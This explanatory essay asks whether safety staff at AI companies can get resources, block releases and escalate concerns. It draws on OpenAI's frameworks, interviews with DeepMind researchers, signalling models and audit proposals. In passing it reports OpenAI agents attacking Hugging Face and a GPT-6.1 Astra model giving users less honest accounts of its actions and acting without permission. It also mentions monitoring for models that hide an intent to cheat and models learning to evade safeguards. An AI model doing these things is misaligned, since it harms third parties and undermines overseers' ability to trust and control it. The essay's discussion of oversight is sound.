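# Whether safety staff at AI companies can get resources, stop releases and raise alarms

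## What safety staff do and who decides

Safety staff at AI companies are employees whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the risks of their employers' AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, both employ safety staff and publish rules on what must happen before they release a powerful model to the public. Safety staff supply much of the evidence for release decisions but rarely make them. Executives usually control computing power, release dates and access to the board of directors, so what a safety team achieves depends heavily on what it can get from them.

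### The jobs

Alignment researchers study how to make models act as their developers intend, and how to notice when they don't. Risk testers measure models' dangerous abilities, work that OpenAI calls "preparedness". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, names four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation of the public; and loss of human control over a model. The severe harms it covers include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

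Safeguards engineers build the barriers around a model. Anthropic's log of changes to its safety rules (Anthropic, 2026) includes a 2024 plan with four of these barriers: checks on who gets access, software that screens requests and answers in real time, a slower and deeper review of the traffic afterwards, and a rapid response to "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting round safeguards. Policy staff write rules for users and for the company itself, and often write the safety reports that accompany a new model.

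An alignment researcher can spend a year on a question that no launch depends on. She is most likely to run short of compute, the processing power, mostly on specialised chips, used for training, testing and research. David Robinson worked much closer to launches, writing the safety reports for 12 of them at OpenAI. When he left in 2026, he complained that rushing from one launch to the next left too little time for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

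Reporting lines also differ, and they change. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, from the minor Substack newsletter aidatumpoint, reports that in 2026 OpenAI merged safety and research under one vice president, Mia Glaese, who answers to the chief research officer, Mark Chen. It also quotes a memo in which Chen told staff that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence". Glaese can delay research without persuading the head of another department, but she is also responsible for that research.

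### From training run to release

The path of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from research to release in September 2026 shows where safety staff have a say. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Some of these rules are newer than Astra. OpenAI began tightening its procedures after a swarm of its agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models, in July 2026.

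During research, staff train and test the model inside sandboxes, which are computing environments that restrict what it can reach. An important part of training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the better attempts. At this stage, safety staff may ask for compute to run their tests, tighter isolation, changes to the tasks or grading, or a halt.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that no frontier run of this kind should continue without structured safety documents. Ideally these would amount to a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use. Other safety-critical industries already rely on safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI, so they are not yet a finished procedure. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra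 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that, under the guidelines, the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist would approve a run. Safety staff would therefore give one of the three approvals. The blogger would add the board and ordinary technical staff, so that the approvals do not all come from one level of management.

Astra was at this stage in August, when OpenAI judged that it might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the higher of two levels in the company's safety framework. A safety framework is a company's published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at the lower level, "High", and during development as well for a Critical one. The higher rating therefore gives safety staff grounds to call for safeguards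 during training, months before anyone sets a launch date.

OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*. It wrote that, with suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security flaws and work out attacks on many well-defended systems without a human directing every stage.

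Internal deployment begins when OpenAI's employees use a model for practical work. Employees can connect the model to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal systems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the November rules. With those connections, the sandbox protects much less. Safety staff may ask for limits on the connections and for closer monitoring. How well monitoring works depends on the model's monitorability, which is how reliably people or software can detect misbehaviour from its written reasoning and actions. In OpenAI's example, a model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that omits it. The published rules for internal use are less extensive than those for launch. OpenAI applies its *Frontier Governance Framework* to internal use only "in some cases", where a model might circumvent oversight.

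Before external deployment, safety staff may ask for more tests, narrower access, stronger safeguards, a later date or no release at all. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model if its residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, exceeds an acceptable level. The company's leadership normally judges what is acceptable. OpenAI released Astra but dropped the release of its intended successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after researchers found in testing that the newer model gave users less honest accounts of its actions and more often went ahead without permission.

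### Resources, releases and escalation

Getting resources, stopping releases and raising alarms are separate powers, and a person can hold one without the others. An alignment lead, who runs research on making models act as their developers intend, may have plenty of computer chips but no say over a launch.

The resources safety staff need are compute and colleagues. A chip running a safety experiment can't also be training a product. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, said when he left in May 2024 that the team had been "struggling for compute", although the company had promised it 20% of its total compute.

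In practice, the power to stop or delay a release extends to the training run before it, where speed matters. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can cut off further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, though this does not settle who may give the order.

Escalation means taking a concern past one's own manager to executives, the board, a regulator or the public. OpenAI counts "employee escalation" among the ways it learns of safety incidents, along with automated monitoring, user feedback and notice from regulators or the press. In February 2026, Anthropic widened its channels for reporting breaches of its safety policy and added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal route may be more important than it seems, because employees who are unsure will seldom want to start by making an accusation.

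The value of each of these powers depends on its form. Advisory power is the right to be heard before someone else decides. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal committee, has this kind of power. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards, the leadership "can approve or reject" the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the result.

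A veto is the right to block a decision in a way that others can reverse only by a stated procedure, if at all. OpenAI's board held one under the company's December 2023 rules. Entrepreneur magazine reported that executives could decide on a release and the directors could overrule them. The risk testers had no veto. Their role was to send monthly reports to the advisory group.

Credibility is the weight that decision-makers give to a person's warnings and requests because of that person's record and perceived motives, and no rule can confer it. When OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as Head of Preparedness in February 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called him "by far the best candidate" and said he would work with him on changes across the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Later that year OpenAI broke up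 the preparedness team, the third safety structure it had dismantled by the count in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Altman's praise did not keep the team together, though the breakup doesn't show whether Scandinaro's own standing suffered.

### Why they disagree

Safety staff and executives can look at the same test results and honestly want different things, because they have to weigh certain losses from a delay against harm that may not happen. Some clashes may still be conscience against greed. California's attorney general, in a suit filed in November 2026, alleges a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

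The August requirements delay work immediately, while rivals keep working. Glaese said that for as long as it took to meet them, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Extra monitoring also uses chips, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the added compute at 20% during development.

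Suppose, for illustration, that delaying a release by a month costs a company $500 million but removes a danger that could do $100 billion of harm. The delay is worthwhile if the probability of that harm is above 0.5%. An executive who puts it at 0.1% expects $100 million of harm and releases on schedule, while a risk tester who puts it at 1% expects $1 billion and waits. It is hard to see what test could settle which estimate is right, because the event has never happened. Both calculations also count the harm in full, which an executive may not do, since the company bears the whole cost of the delay while strangers would bear most of the harm.

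Delaying a release can also make people less safe. OpenAI cites its president, Greg Brockman, on a "defenders window", a limited period in which advanced AI can help defenders strengthen critical systems before powerful offensive abilities spread. By that argument, holding back a model like Astra leaves hospitals and power grids with weaker tools for longer. This is a genuine safety concern, though it supports early access for defenders better than it supports a general release.

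Release decisions depend heavily on whether a model can go out unless someone shows it is dangerous, or is held back until its makers show it is safe. In 2025 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, accused the company of leaning towards release unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI has since become somewhat more cautious, at least on paper. It has treated models as crossing a danger threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. Someone must still decide which safeguards are good enough.

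### Three views of influence

Some people think safety staff gain influence by earning credibility, because executives give compute and time to people whose record and motives they trust. Others think trust is not enough when a launch is at stake, so safety staff need formal authority, above all a veto that executives cannot waive. A third group replies that a company can rewrite any rule it wrote itself, and that safety staff keep their influence only if courts, regulators, the press and independent evaluators put pressure on the company.

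The disagreement is largely about facts. If credibility is enough, companies should keep their promises of resources to trusted people even when chips are scarce, and Leike's complaint suggests they may not. If formal authority is what counts, the rules have to hold even when following them would set the company back. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 as its models reached the thresholds in it, though it said it was making the safeguards tougher. Boards matter to both arguments because a director's veto helps only if directors learn of a problem in time and are willing to act on it.

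Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, over their handling of sensitive information. The three wrote in an open letter that the company's communications about the firing had left former colleagues "afraid to speak" (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). OpenAI replied in a statement that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

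## The view that influence comes from credibility

Google DeepMind, the laboratory that makes Google's Gemini models, gives its safety staff no veto over releases. Rohin Shah leads its work on the safety and alignment of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can). In an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025 for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation with a podcast, Shah called his team's role advisory. If the team recommends one thing and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, prefers another, Pichai decides. Shah thinks it is unhealthy for safety staff to see themselves as the company's adversaries, and he describes his job as giving decision-makers the information they need to decide well.

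The best argument for relying on trust is that most decisions that affect a model's safety are not launch decisions. Engineers constantly choose training data, grading methods and monitoring tools, and a veto over releases affects few of those choices. An adviser they trust can influence all of them, often before anyone has a plan to defend. Executives can't check most technical claims about risk themselves, so they have to judge the person making them.

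Trusted people can also change their advice faster than a company can change a rule. Shah gives the example that, two or three years before the interview, some researchers wanted to add more writing about AI alignment to models' training data so that models would be better at helping with alignment research. Opinion has since shifted towards filtering that writing out, because a model might take on the character of a malicious AI from it or learn to evade the safeguards it describes. A company that had promised to follow the first recommendation would still be bound by it.

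### How insiders say they gain influence

Neel Nanda runs a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he used to assume a large company would already be doing anything safe and profitable, and would forbid anything safe and unprofitable. He now thinks this was badly wrong, because most people are busy with their own part of the company and nobody has the job of looking for what it has missed. He also thinks many useful safety measures have no opponents but won't happen for a long time unless a safety team carries them out.

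Larger decisions need the attention of senior people. Nanda advises working out who decides, building a reputation with them as competent and thoughtful, and becoming someone they call on for advice. This takes a lot of time away from research and sometimes means disappointing people who share one's worries. Nanda wants DeepMind's safety staff to say so when something is scaremongering, and to describe a somewhat concerning result as somewhat concerning, because he thinks nobody will listen to a serious warning otherwise. He refuses to give public estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, partly because people would give his guess more weight than his expertise deserves.

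Nanda's main example of a trusted adviser is Shah, whom he considers very influential. Shah is also his manager, so the praise is weak evidence, although Nanda is well placed to describe the method.

Useful work on products is another way to earn trust. Nanda argues that safety research with no prospect of making models more useful is probably bad research, with some exceptions such as testing, because the aim is a model that does what people want. He says that the people who choose what goes into Gemini ask whether a technique solves a problem they care about, how it affects the model's performance, what it costs to run and how hard it is to install. Academic researchers often neglect performance. A monitor that catches would-be cybercriminals is no use if it also flags ordinary customers.

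Nanda uses an imagined "Golden Rule Gemini" to show why installation matters. Engineers would find the pattern inside the model that corresponds to being ethical and strengthen it. This would add very little computation, but it would mean changing finely tuned code that many teams share, and each team would have to check that its own work still ran. A separate program that only reads the model's output would meet much less resistance. It also helps to have written the code already, because accepting a finished change is less work for a busy engineer than building one.

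Shah says such small practicalities matter so much because Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from following instructions to speaking several languages, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly upset any of the others. The company can therefore make only a few of the many possible safety changes at a time, he says. He advises outsiders to treat AI companies as apathetic, even though he thinks they do care, and to spell out what the companies should do and show that it won't damage anything else. Each change that safety staff get accepted probably takes the place of another, so they need to choose their requests carefully.

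An executive sponsor can take a request further than the person who made it. When Shah thinks something is wrong with a launch, he goes to his manager, Anca Dragan, a former head of safety who now co-leads Gemini's post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how the model behaves. If she agrees, she takes the matter up a level and recommends against the launch. Dragan has more influence over Gemini than a safety lead normally would, but like Mia Glaese at OpenAI, she also shares responsibility for the work she may have to delay.

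Beth Barnes, who founded METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, doubts that technical staff are suited to this, according to Wiblin. Many researchers join AI companies hoping to influence big decisions, but that requires talking to everyone involved and building agreement, while researchers spend most of their time on research. Nanda partly agrees. He says that at DeepMind a few senior people deal with the rest of the organisation, and most safety researchers contribute by giving those people good evidence and working tools. If he is right, a large safety team's influence depends on a few people's relationships, and could shrink quickly when one of them leaves.

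Preparation matters too, because a safety team has more to offer in an emergency if it already has a solution. Nanda likes safety frameworks for this reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks, which was below the level at which DeepMind had said it would have protections in place. Nanda says this created a lot of energy for building them in advance. The safety team had influence here without a crisis, but that influence came partly from a written threshold as well as from trust, because the threshold gave colleagues a reason to care about the problem that month.

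In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) considers what safety staff could do if nobody senior trusted them much. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which develops ways to limit the damage a misaligned model could do. He imagines a company in a hurry that doesn't take the danger of misaligned models seriously but employs ten people who do. The ten have little political capital, so they have to make it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them. Their safety measures must use little compute, perhaps 3% of the company's, and make very little work for anyone else, or the company will soon remove the measures. The measures can still be complicated if only the ten have to deal with the complications. Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could reduce the risk substantially in this way.

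Shah disagreed in the comments. In his experience, almost all useful work disrupts other people's, since even asking colleagues for information interrupts them. The exception he gave was monitoring a company's internal use of its models after the fact, which he thought would disturb only a few people. He also thought 3% of the compute was far too optimistic. Ten people out of a thousand researchers would be 1% of the staff, and he guessed they might get 0.3% of the compute, because the company would value their work less than other people's. Another commenter worried that the company might conclude that people who fear misalignment cause trouble, and stop hiring them.

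This argument is about an imaginary company, so neither side can prove much. But if safety measures inconvenience other people as often as Shah says, even modest safety work uses up goodwill, and staff who start with none will struggle to do anything.

### What false alarms cost

A calculation with invented numbers shows why an executive might reasonably ignore an adviser who is good at spotting danger. Suppose 2% of a company's planned releases would cause serious harm, and its safety adviser catches 80% of those but also raises a false alarm on 10% of the safe releases. Out of 1,000 releases, 20 are dangerous and she warns about 16 of them. She also warns about 98 of the 980 safe ones. Only 16 of her 114 warnings are correct, so a release she warns about has about a 14% chance of causing serious harm, compared with 2% for releases overall.

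A second adviser catches the same 80% but has a false-alarm rate of 2%. He gives about 20 mistaken warnings, and a warning from him raises the chance of harm to about 45%. In general, if *f* is the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

chance of harm after a warning = (0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × *f*).

Suppose that delaying a release costs $50 million and prevents a harm that would cost $200 million, so delay is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above 25%. After a warning from the first adviser, the expected harm is about $28 million, which is less than the cost of delay, so the executive releases the model. After a warning from the second, it is about $90 million, so the executive waits. The first adviser spots as many dangers as the second, but 16 harmful releases go ahead despite her correct warnings.

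She could get people to listen by cutting her false-alarm rate to below about 5%. Catching more dangers would hardly help, because even if she caught all 20, a warning from her would mean only a 17% chance of harm at her present false-alarm rate. This supports Nanda's insistence on calling out scaremongering, at least for moderate harms.

The argument is much weaker for very large harms. If a harm would cost $1 billion, delay is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 5%, and the first adviser's warning is easily enough to justify it. OpenAI's framework covers harms of at least that size. The adviser's reputation isn't a sufficient reason to dismiss a noisy warning about one of them. An executive who does so must think the danger was much less likely than 2% before the warning, or must be leaving out some of the harm to other people.

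In practice, nobody knows an adviser's false-alarm rate. Over a dozen launches, the first adviser would give one or two warnings on average and the second would probably give none, which is far too few to tell them apart. It is also not always clear afterwards who was right. If the company delays a release and fixes the problem, no harm occurs, and people who never believed the warning may go on thinking it was false.

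Executives therefore have to judge safety staff on other things, such as whether their smaller technical predictions come true and whether they admit when evidence is weak. Someone who builds a tool that works in a product can get a hearing on unrelated questions. This seems a reasonable way to judge engineering ability, but it is a less reliable way to judge whether somebody is right about a danger nobody has seen before.

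### What an adviser's motives do to a warning

Even a very accurate adviser may want something different from the executive. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how this affects advice. A sender with private information sends a signal to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender reveals only the range in which the truth lies. The closer their preferences, the better the receiver does on average, assuming that they settle on the most informative pattern of communication available to them.

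Suppose danger runs from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. An executive wants safeguards that exactly match the danger, and a safety adviser always wants 0.1 more. Each suffers a loss equal to the square of the gap between the safeguards chosen and the level they prefer. If the executive believed exact reports, the adviser would report 0.6 when the danger was 0.5. The executive would expect this and discount the report, so the adviser would exaggerate further, and soon the executive could learn nothing from exact figures.

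The adviser can still credibly say "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The executive sets safeguards at the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. At a danger of exactly 0.3, the adviser would like safeguards of 0.4, which is halfway between those two responses, so she gains nothing by misreporting in either direction. If she wanted only 0.05 more than the executive, she could credibly send three different messages. If she wanted 0.25 more, she could not credibly convey anything.

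This is a serious problem for safety staff whom executives suspect of wanting to slow AI down whatever the evidence. It also provides a stronger reason than politeness for Nanda's advice to be neutral. But the model assumes that talk costs nothing, that the receiver can't check it, and that both sides reason correctly about each other's aims. Safety staff can often offer more than claims that can't be checked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a later paper, contrasts this approach with models in which people can withhold information but can't lie, because others can verify it. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, examines an intermediate case, where some messages cost nothing and others are costly to falsify.

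A test result that a sceptical engineer can reproduce is much harder to dismiss as exaggeration than a hunch about next year's model, whatever the motives of the person who ran the test. Reproducible results are therefore most valuable to staff whose colleagues least trust their motives, although these staff could still choose which results to show.

The political scientist Randall Calvert concluded in 1985 that a rational decision-maker may do well to consult a biased adviser. His model assumes that the decision-maker wants the best expected outcome and that advice is imperfect in a specified way, but not that biased advice is cheaper or valuable in itself. Biased advice can help because people sometimes recommend against their own bias. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy and argued that such a recommendation can alert a leader to dangers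 in a way that a neutral adviser's can't. For this to work, the leader has to know which way the adviser leans.

Suppose a product manager who nearly always wants to release notices only 10% of dangerous releases but never objects to a safe one. When he objects, the executive can be certain that the release is dangerous. *Audi Alteram Partem* (Montanari and Nunnari, 2024) uses a model in which a report that goes against the source's bias fully reveals the truth. By the same reasoning, Dragan's objection to a launch at DeepMind should carry more weight than the same objection from Shah, because Dragan helps to build Gemini.

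Companies may still do better to keep their safety staff than to replace them with enthusiasts. Each of the product manager's warnings is worth more, but over 1,000 releases he would catch only 2 of the 20 dangerous ones. At the earlier prices, acting on his warnings would save the company $300 million after the cost of the delays. Acting on the warnings of the safety adviser with the 2% false-alarm rate would save it about $1.4 billion, even though more than half of them are wrong.

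Montanari and Nunnari also tested how people choose between biased sources. They asked 201 Americans online to guess the colour of a ball after consulting one of two experts, one biased towards blue and the other towards red. Blue was always the more likely colour. When the experts were equally reliable, participants chose the blue expert in 66% to 70% of decisions, as the theory recommends. When the red expert was more reliable, they chose the blue expert only 24% of the time, even when blue was so likely that the blue expert was still the better choice.

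This is mildly encouraging for safety staff, because people sought out a reliable source that leaned against what they expected. But the experimenters told participants how reliable each expert was and paid them a dollar for a correct guess about the colour of the ball. The participants also had no product launch at stake.

### What field studies found

The interviews with Nanda and Shah reflect the experience of two people who have done well at one company. Studies of responsible-AI staff, who work on problems such as unfair or intrusive uses of AI, are less encouraging.

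Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people who do responsible AI work in industry. Much of the work depended on individual initiative, and companies seldom measured or rewarded it. Bad press was a common reason for companies to act. That fits poorly with the idea that executives act because they trust their advisers, though press coverage may have worked only where somebody inside had a plan ready.

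For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed about two dozen technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers had trouble getting attention in companies that focused on launches, and trouble showing results in companies that relied on numerical targets. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they depended on. People who raised ethical problems took on considerable personal risk, particularly if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

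The finding about reorganisations is probably the most damaging for the credibility view. A safety researcher may spend two years winning the trust of a product team that is then dissolved. OpenAI had dismantled three safety structures by 2026. Some of the trust their members had personally earned must have been with managers who no longer made decisions that mattered to them.

Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns at work for *It's about power* (2023). The concerns ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether their industry should exist. Insecure personal circumstances and employers' incentives limited what the engineers could do, and even those in fairly strong positions often couldn't get a concern resolved. Since companies generally value skilled engineers, this suggests that respect for someone's technical work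 doesn't automatically extend to their objections.

These studies don't settle whether credibility brings influence for the people who test frontier models for catastrophic risks. Most of the participants had other jobs, and the interviews took place before companies began treating models as potentially dangerous under published frameworks. The studies also record what workers said about their own influence, without comparing trusted and distrusted staff who made similar requests. Still, they make it hard to believe that competence and good relationships are usually enough to give staff influence.

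Shah also said that Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers on AI risk and ask what had changed their minds about safety. As he remembers it, all but one named an improvement in what AI could do, such as the release of GPT-4. They were researchers rather than executives, and they may not have noticed how much their colleagues' arguments had prepared them. Still, improvements in AI seem to have changed their minds more than any adviser did.

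### Keeping quiet to stay credible

The main objection to the credibility view is that staff can protect their standing by not raising concerns that would cost the company a lot. Staff may do this without being cowardly. A researcher who can win only a few arguments a year may decide to save her influence for a worse danger, and do the same the following year. Throughout this time, her colleagues still find her reasonable and easy to work with.

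The earlier example shows how hard this would be to notice. Suppose the adviser with the 2% false-alarm rate becomes more reluctant to speak and gives half as many warnings, both correct and false. He now catches 40% of dangerous releases and raises false alarms on 1% of safe ones. A warning from him still means a 45% chance of harm, so he is as credible as before, and an executive who looks only at how often his warnings prove correct would see no change. But he now misses 12 of 20 dangerous releases rather than 4, and the company's savings fall by half.

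Shah describes a milder form of the same pressure. Launch schedules matter a great deal to a company, so tests that must finish before a launch have to be fast. He says safety staff can push for more time, but not an unlimited amount. He concludes that companies should test earlier, on previous models, and leave a margin of safety, because capabilities usually improve fairly smoothly. He makes an exception for a model's tendency to misbehave, which can change a lot between versions. His conclusion may well be sensible, but it would also suit an adviser who wanted to avoid a fight over launch dates. Outsiders would find it very difficult to tell whether such advice came from good judgement or accommodation, and the adviser himself may not find it much easier.

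Defenders of the credibility view can reasonably reply that staff build trust in order to use it. Nanda wants safety staff to play down weak evidence so that people will believe them when the evidence is strong, so staff who say nothing about strong evidence have misunderstood the advice. Loud staff may also achieve less than they think, because the executive in the example ignores the first adviser every time. Companies do sometimes accept large costs after their own researchers report a problem. OpenAI did so when it dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, though by then it was also under considerable outside pressure.

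This reply sets out what trustworthy advisers ought to do but gives them little protection when they do it. Someone who has spent years earning executives' trust has more to lose from an unwelcome warning than a newcomer has. Nanda's own enthusiasm for frameworks suggests a partial remedy. If staff and executives agree in advance which test results would require which safeguards, an adviser who points to a bad result is asking the company to keep to its plan. She doesn't have to decide whether this launch is worth risking her reputation over. This works only if the executives don't move the threshold later.

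## The view that safety staff need formal authority

When a safety employee leaves a company, her credibility goes with her. Supporters of formal authority want power to come with the job instead, so that even a new hire whom no executive knows could stop a release in her first week. In the fullest version of the idea, safety staff have a budget that executives can't cut, direct access to the board and a veto over releases.

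The budget matters because a safety team that has to ask for compute every few months is often asking the people whose launch it may delay. This can go badly even if those people aren't hostile, because when chips are short, work that brings a launch closer has far more supporters than a test that might postpone it. The line to the board matters because most directors work part-time and know mainly what executives tell them. A safety lead who reports through the head of research depends on him to pass on her doubts about his own work.

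If safety staff can veto a release, the people who want it must persuade them to approve it. Without a veto, safety staff have to persuade others to stop the release, and it goes ahead if they say nothing. Requiring an adviser's signature partly deals with advisers who give fewer warnings to protect their reputations, because they can no longer stay out of the decision. An adviser might still sign for a release despite having doubts, but the approval would be on record under their name.

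A veto is most useful where a company would bear only part of the harm it might cause. When the harm would cost $1 billion and a delay $50 million, even the earlier adviser whose warnings are right only about 14% of the time gives good reason to wait. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, its executives compare an expected loss of $14 million with $50 million and release the model. In general, they wait only if

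*s* × *p* × *H* > *D*,

where *s* is the share of the harm that falls on the company, *p* is the chance of harm after the warning, *H* is the size of the harm and *D* is the cost of delay. Here the company would have to bear at least 36% of the harm before its executives listened. For the more accurate adviser, whose warnings are right 45% of the time, the figure is 11%. Credibility narrows the gap considerably, but at a tenth even he fails to stop the release.

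### Three lines of defence

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, has proposed that AI companies borrow their structure from banks and other industries with long experience of managing risk. His paper *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) describes a model that splits responsibility for risk between three groups.

The people who create a risk have to manage it. At an AI company, these are the research leads in charge of individual projects and, above them, an executive such as the chief technology officer. A second group, mainly risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff, gives them expert help but also monitors and challenges their work. Internal auditors, the last line of defense, check everyone else's work and report to the board independently of management.

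Alignment researchers have no obvious place in the model. Schuett thought that technical safety, ethics and policy teams could do the monitoring and challenging, but noted that they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. On balance, he advised companies against giving them the job. A company could therefore adopt the whole model and leave its safety researchers with no more power than before. Under the model, risk managers can challenge a decision and auditors can report it, but neither can veto it, and only the executives or the board can reverse it.

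In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew of the model said their organisations followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence, a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, covers only internal audit. Managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, but their perception may not reflect an actual fall in risk.

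Critics of the model say that risk managers often sit too close to the people who make the profits, lack the expertise to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what those people choose to show them. The last point applies especially to AI, because a risk manager who can't run her own tests on an AI model has to trust the results its developers give her.

### Auditors who report to the board

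In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) explains that while a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer. For instance, the head of internal audit might report that the method behind an estimate is flawed.

Schuett gives several examples of what auditors could do at an AI company. The people who build a model often run many of its safety tests too, and may unintentionally play down worrying results. Auditors could ask how the company chose its tests and sit in when staff discuss the results. They could also try to predict later results from earlier ones, to learn how much a test shows about a model's behaviour elsewhere. Where a safety framework requires a pause unless safeguards are adequate, everyone involved has a strong reason to decide that they are.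 Auditors could attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents to find out whether the company had properly assessed the safeguards or only completed the formalities.

He also suggests that whistleblowers could go to auditors. An engineer whose research lead had threatened to fire her could talk to an auditor, who doesn't answer to management but still works for the company, so she wouldn't have to reveal secrets to an outsider. The auditor could then take the case to the board.

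Internal auditors might delay a release even if they have no power to forbid it. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4. Schuett thinks it plausible that internal auditors would have found flaws in some of the company's methods and reported the serious ones to the board, and that the board might then have had the company repeat the tests. He estimates that this could have delayed the release by a few more weeks or months. His estimate seems fair, but it assumes that directors would be willing to displease their chief executive over a question of method.

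At the time, none of the leading AI developers appeared to have such auditors, and few people knew both auditing and AI. The follow-up proposal *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) covers practical questions such as how much technical information auditors need, whether to hire them from outside, and how often they can audit without slowing the company too much.

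### What experts said in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey from April and May 2023, which asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. Of the 51 who replied (55.4%), 25 worked at AI companies. Some statements were optional, so fewer people answered them. The table shows the results most relevant to formal authority, with average scores on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

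| Companies should have or do the following | Answers | Agree | Disagree | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A significant fraction of staff working on safety | 51 | 96.1% | 0% | 1.69 |
| A pause in development if tests find sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 51 | 92.2% | 3.9% | 1.61 |
| Internal auditors who report directly to the board | 51 | 86.3% | 5.9% | 1.29 |
| At least two people making each critical decision | 38 | 84.2% | 2.6% | 1.43 |
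| A risk committee of the board | 37 | 81.1% | 5.4% | 1.39 |
| A chief risk officer | 38 | 78.9% | 2.6% | 1.38 |

These figures are weaker support than they appear, because the experts agreed with nearly every statement. Average agreement was 85.2%, so support for internal audit was about typical. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording of their statements had raised agreement. An expert could easily favour having a chief risk officer, for example, without saying what she could do if the chief executive disagreed with her.

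Company staff were less keen than academics on internal audit (an average of 1.12 against 1.73) and on pausing development (1.36 against 1.91), but the groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant. A difference in this direction would be unsurprising, since company staff would have to work under these measures.

No statement mentioned a veto. When invited to add missing practices, one respondent proposed similar controls, which would prevent any single person or group from deploying a system found to be potentially harmful or illegal under the company's own procedures.

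### The loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam had come off during launch and damaged its wing. NASA had plenty of safety staff. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investigators had called NASA's safety system "silent" because budget cuts had left it short of people, independence and authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find that NASA had fixed these problems. Instead, it found a "broken safety culture" with echoes of Challenger, the aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported. NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s.

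The investigators traced much of the problem to who made the technical decisions. Managers of the shuttle programme had to meet a schedule and a budget, and they also decided when a flight could go ahead without meeting a technical requirement. Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Foam had come loose on earlier flights and the shuttles had returned, and a manager with a launch date to meet can easily treat that history as proof of safety.

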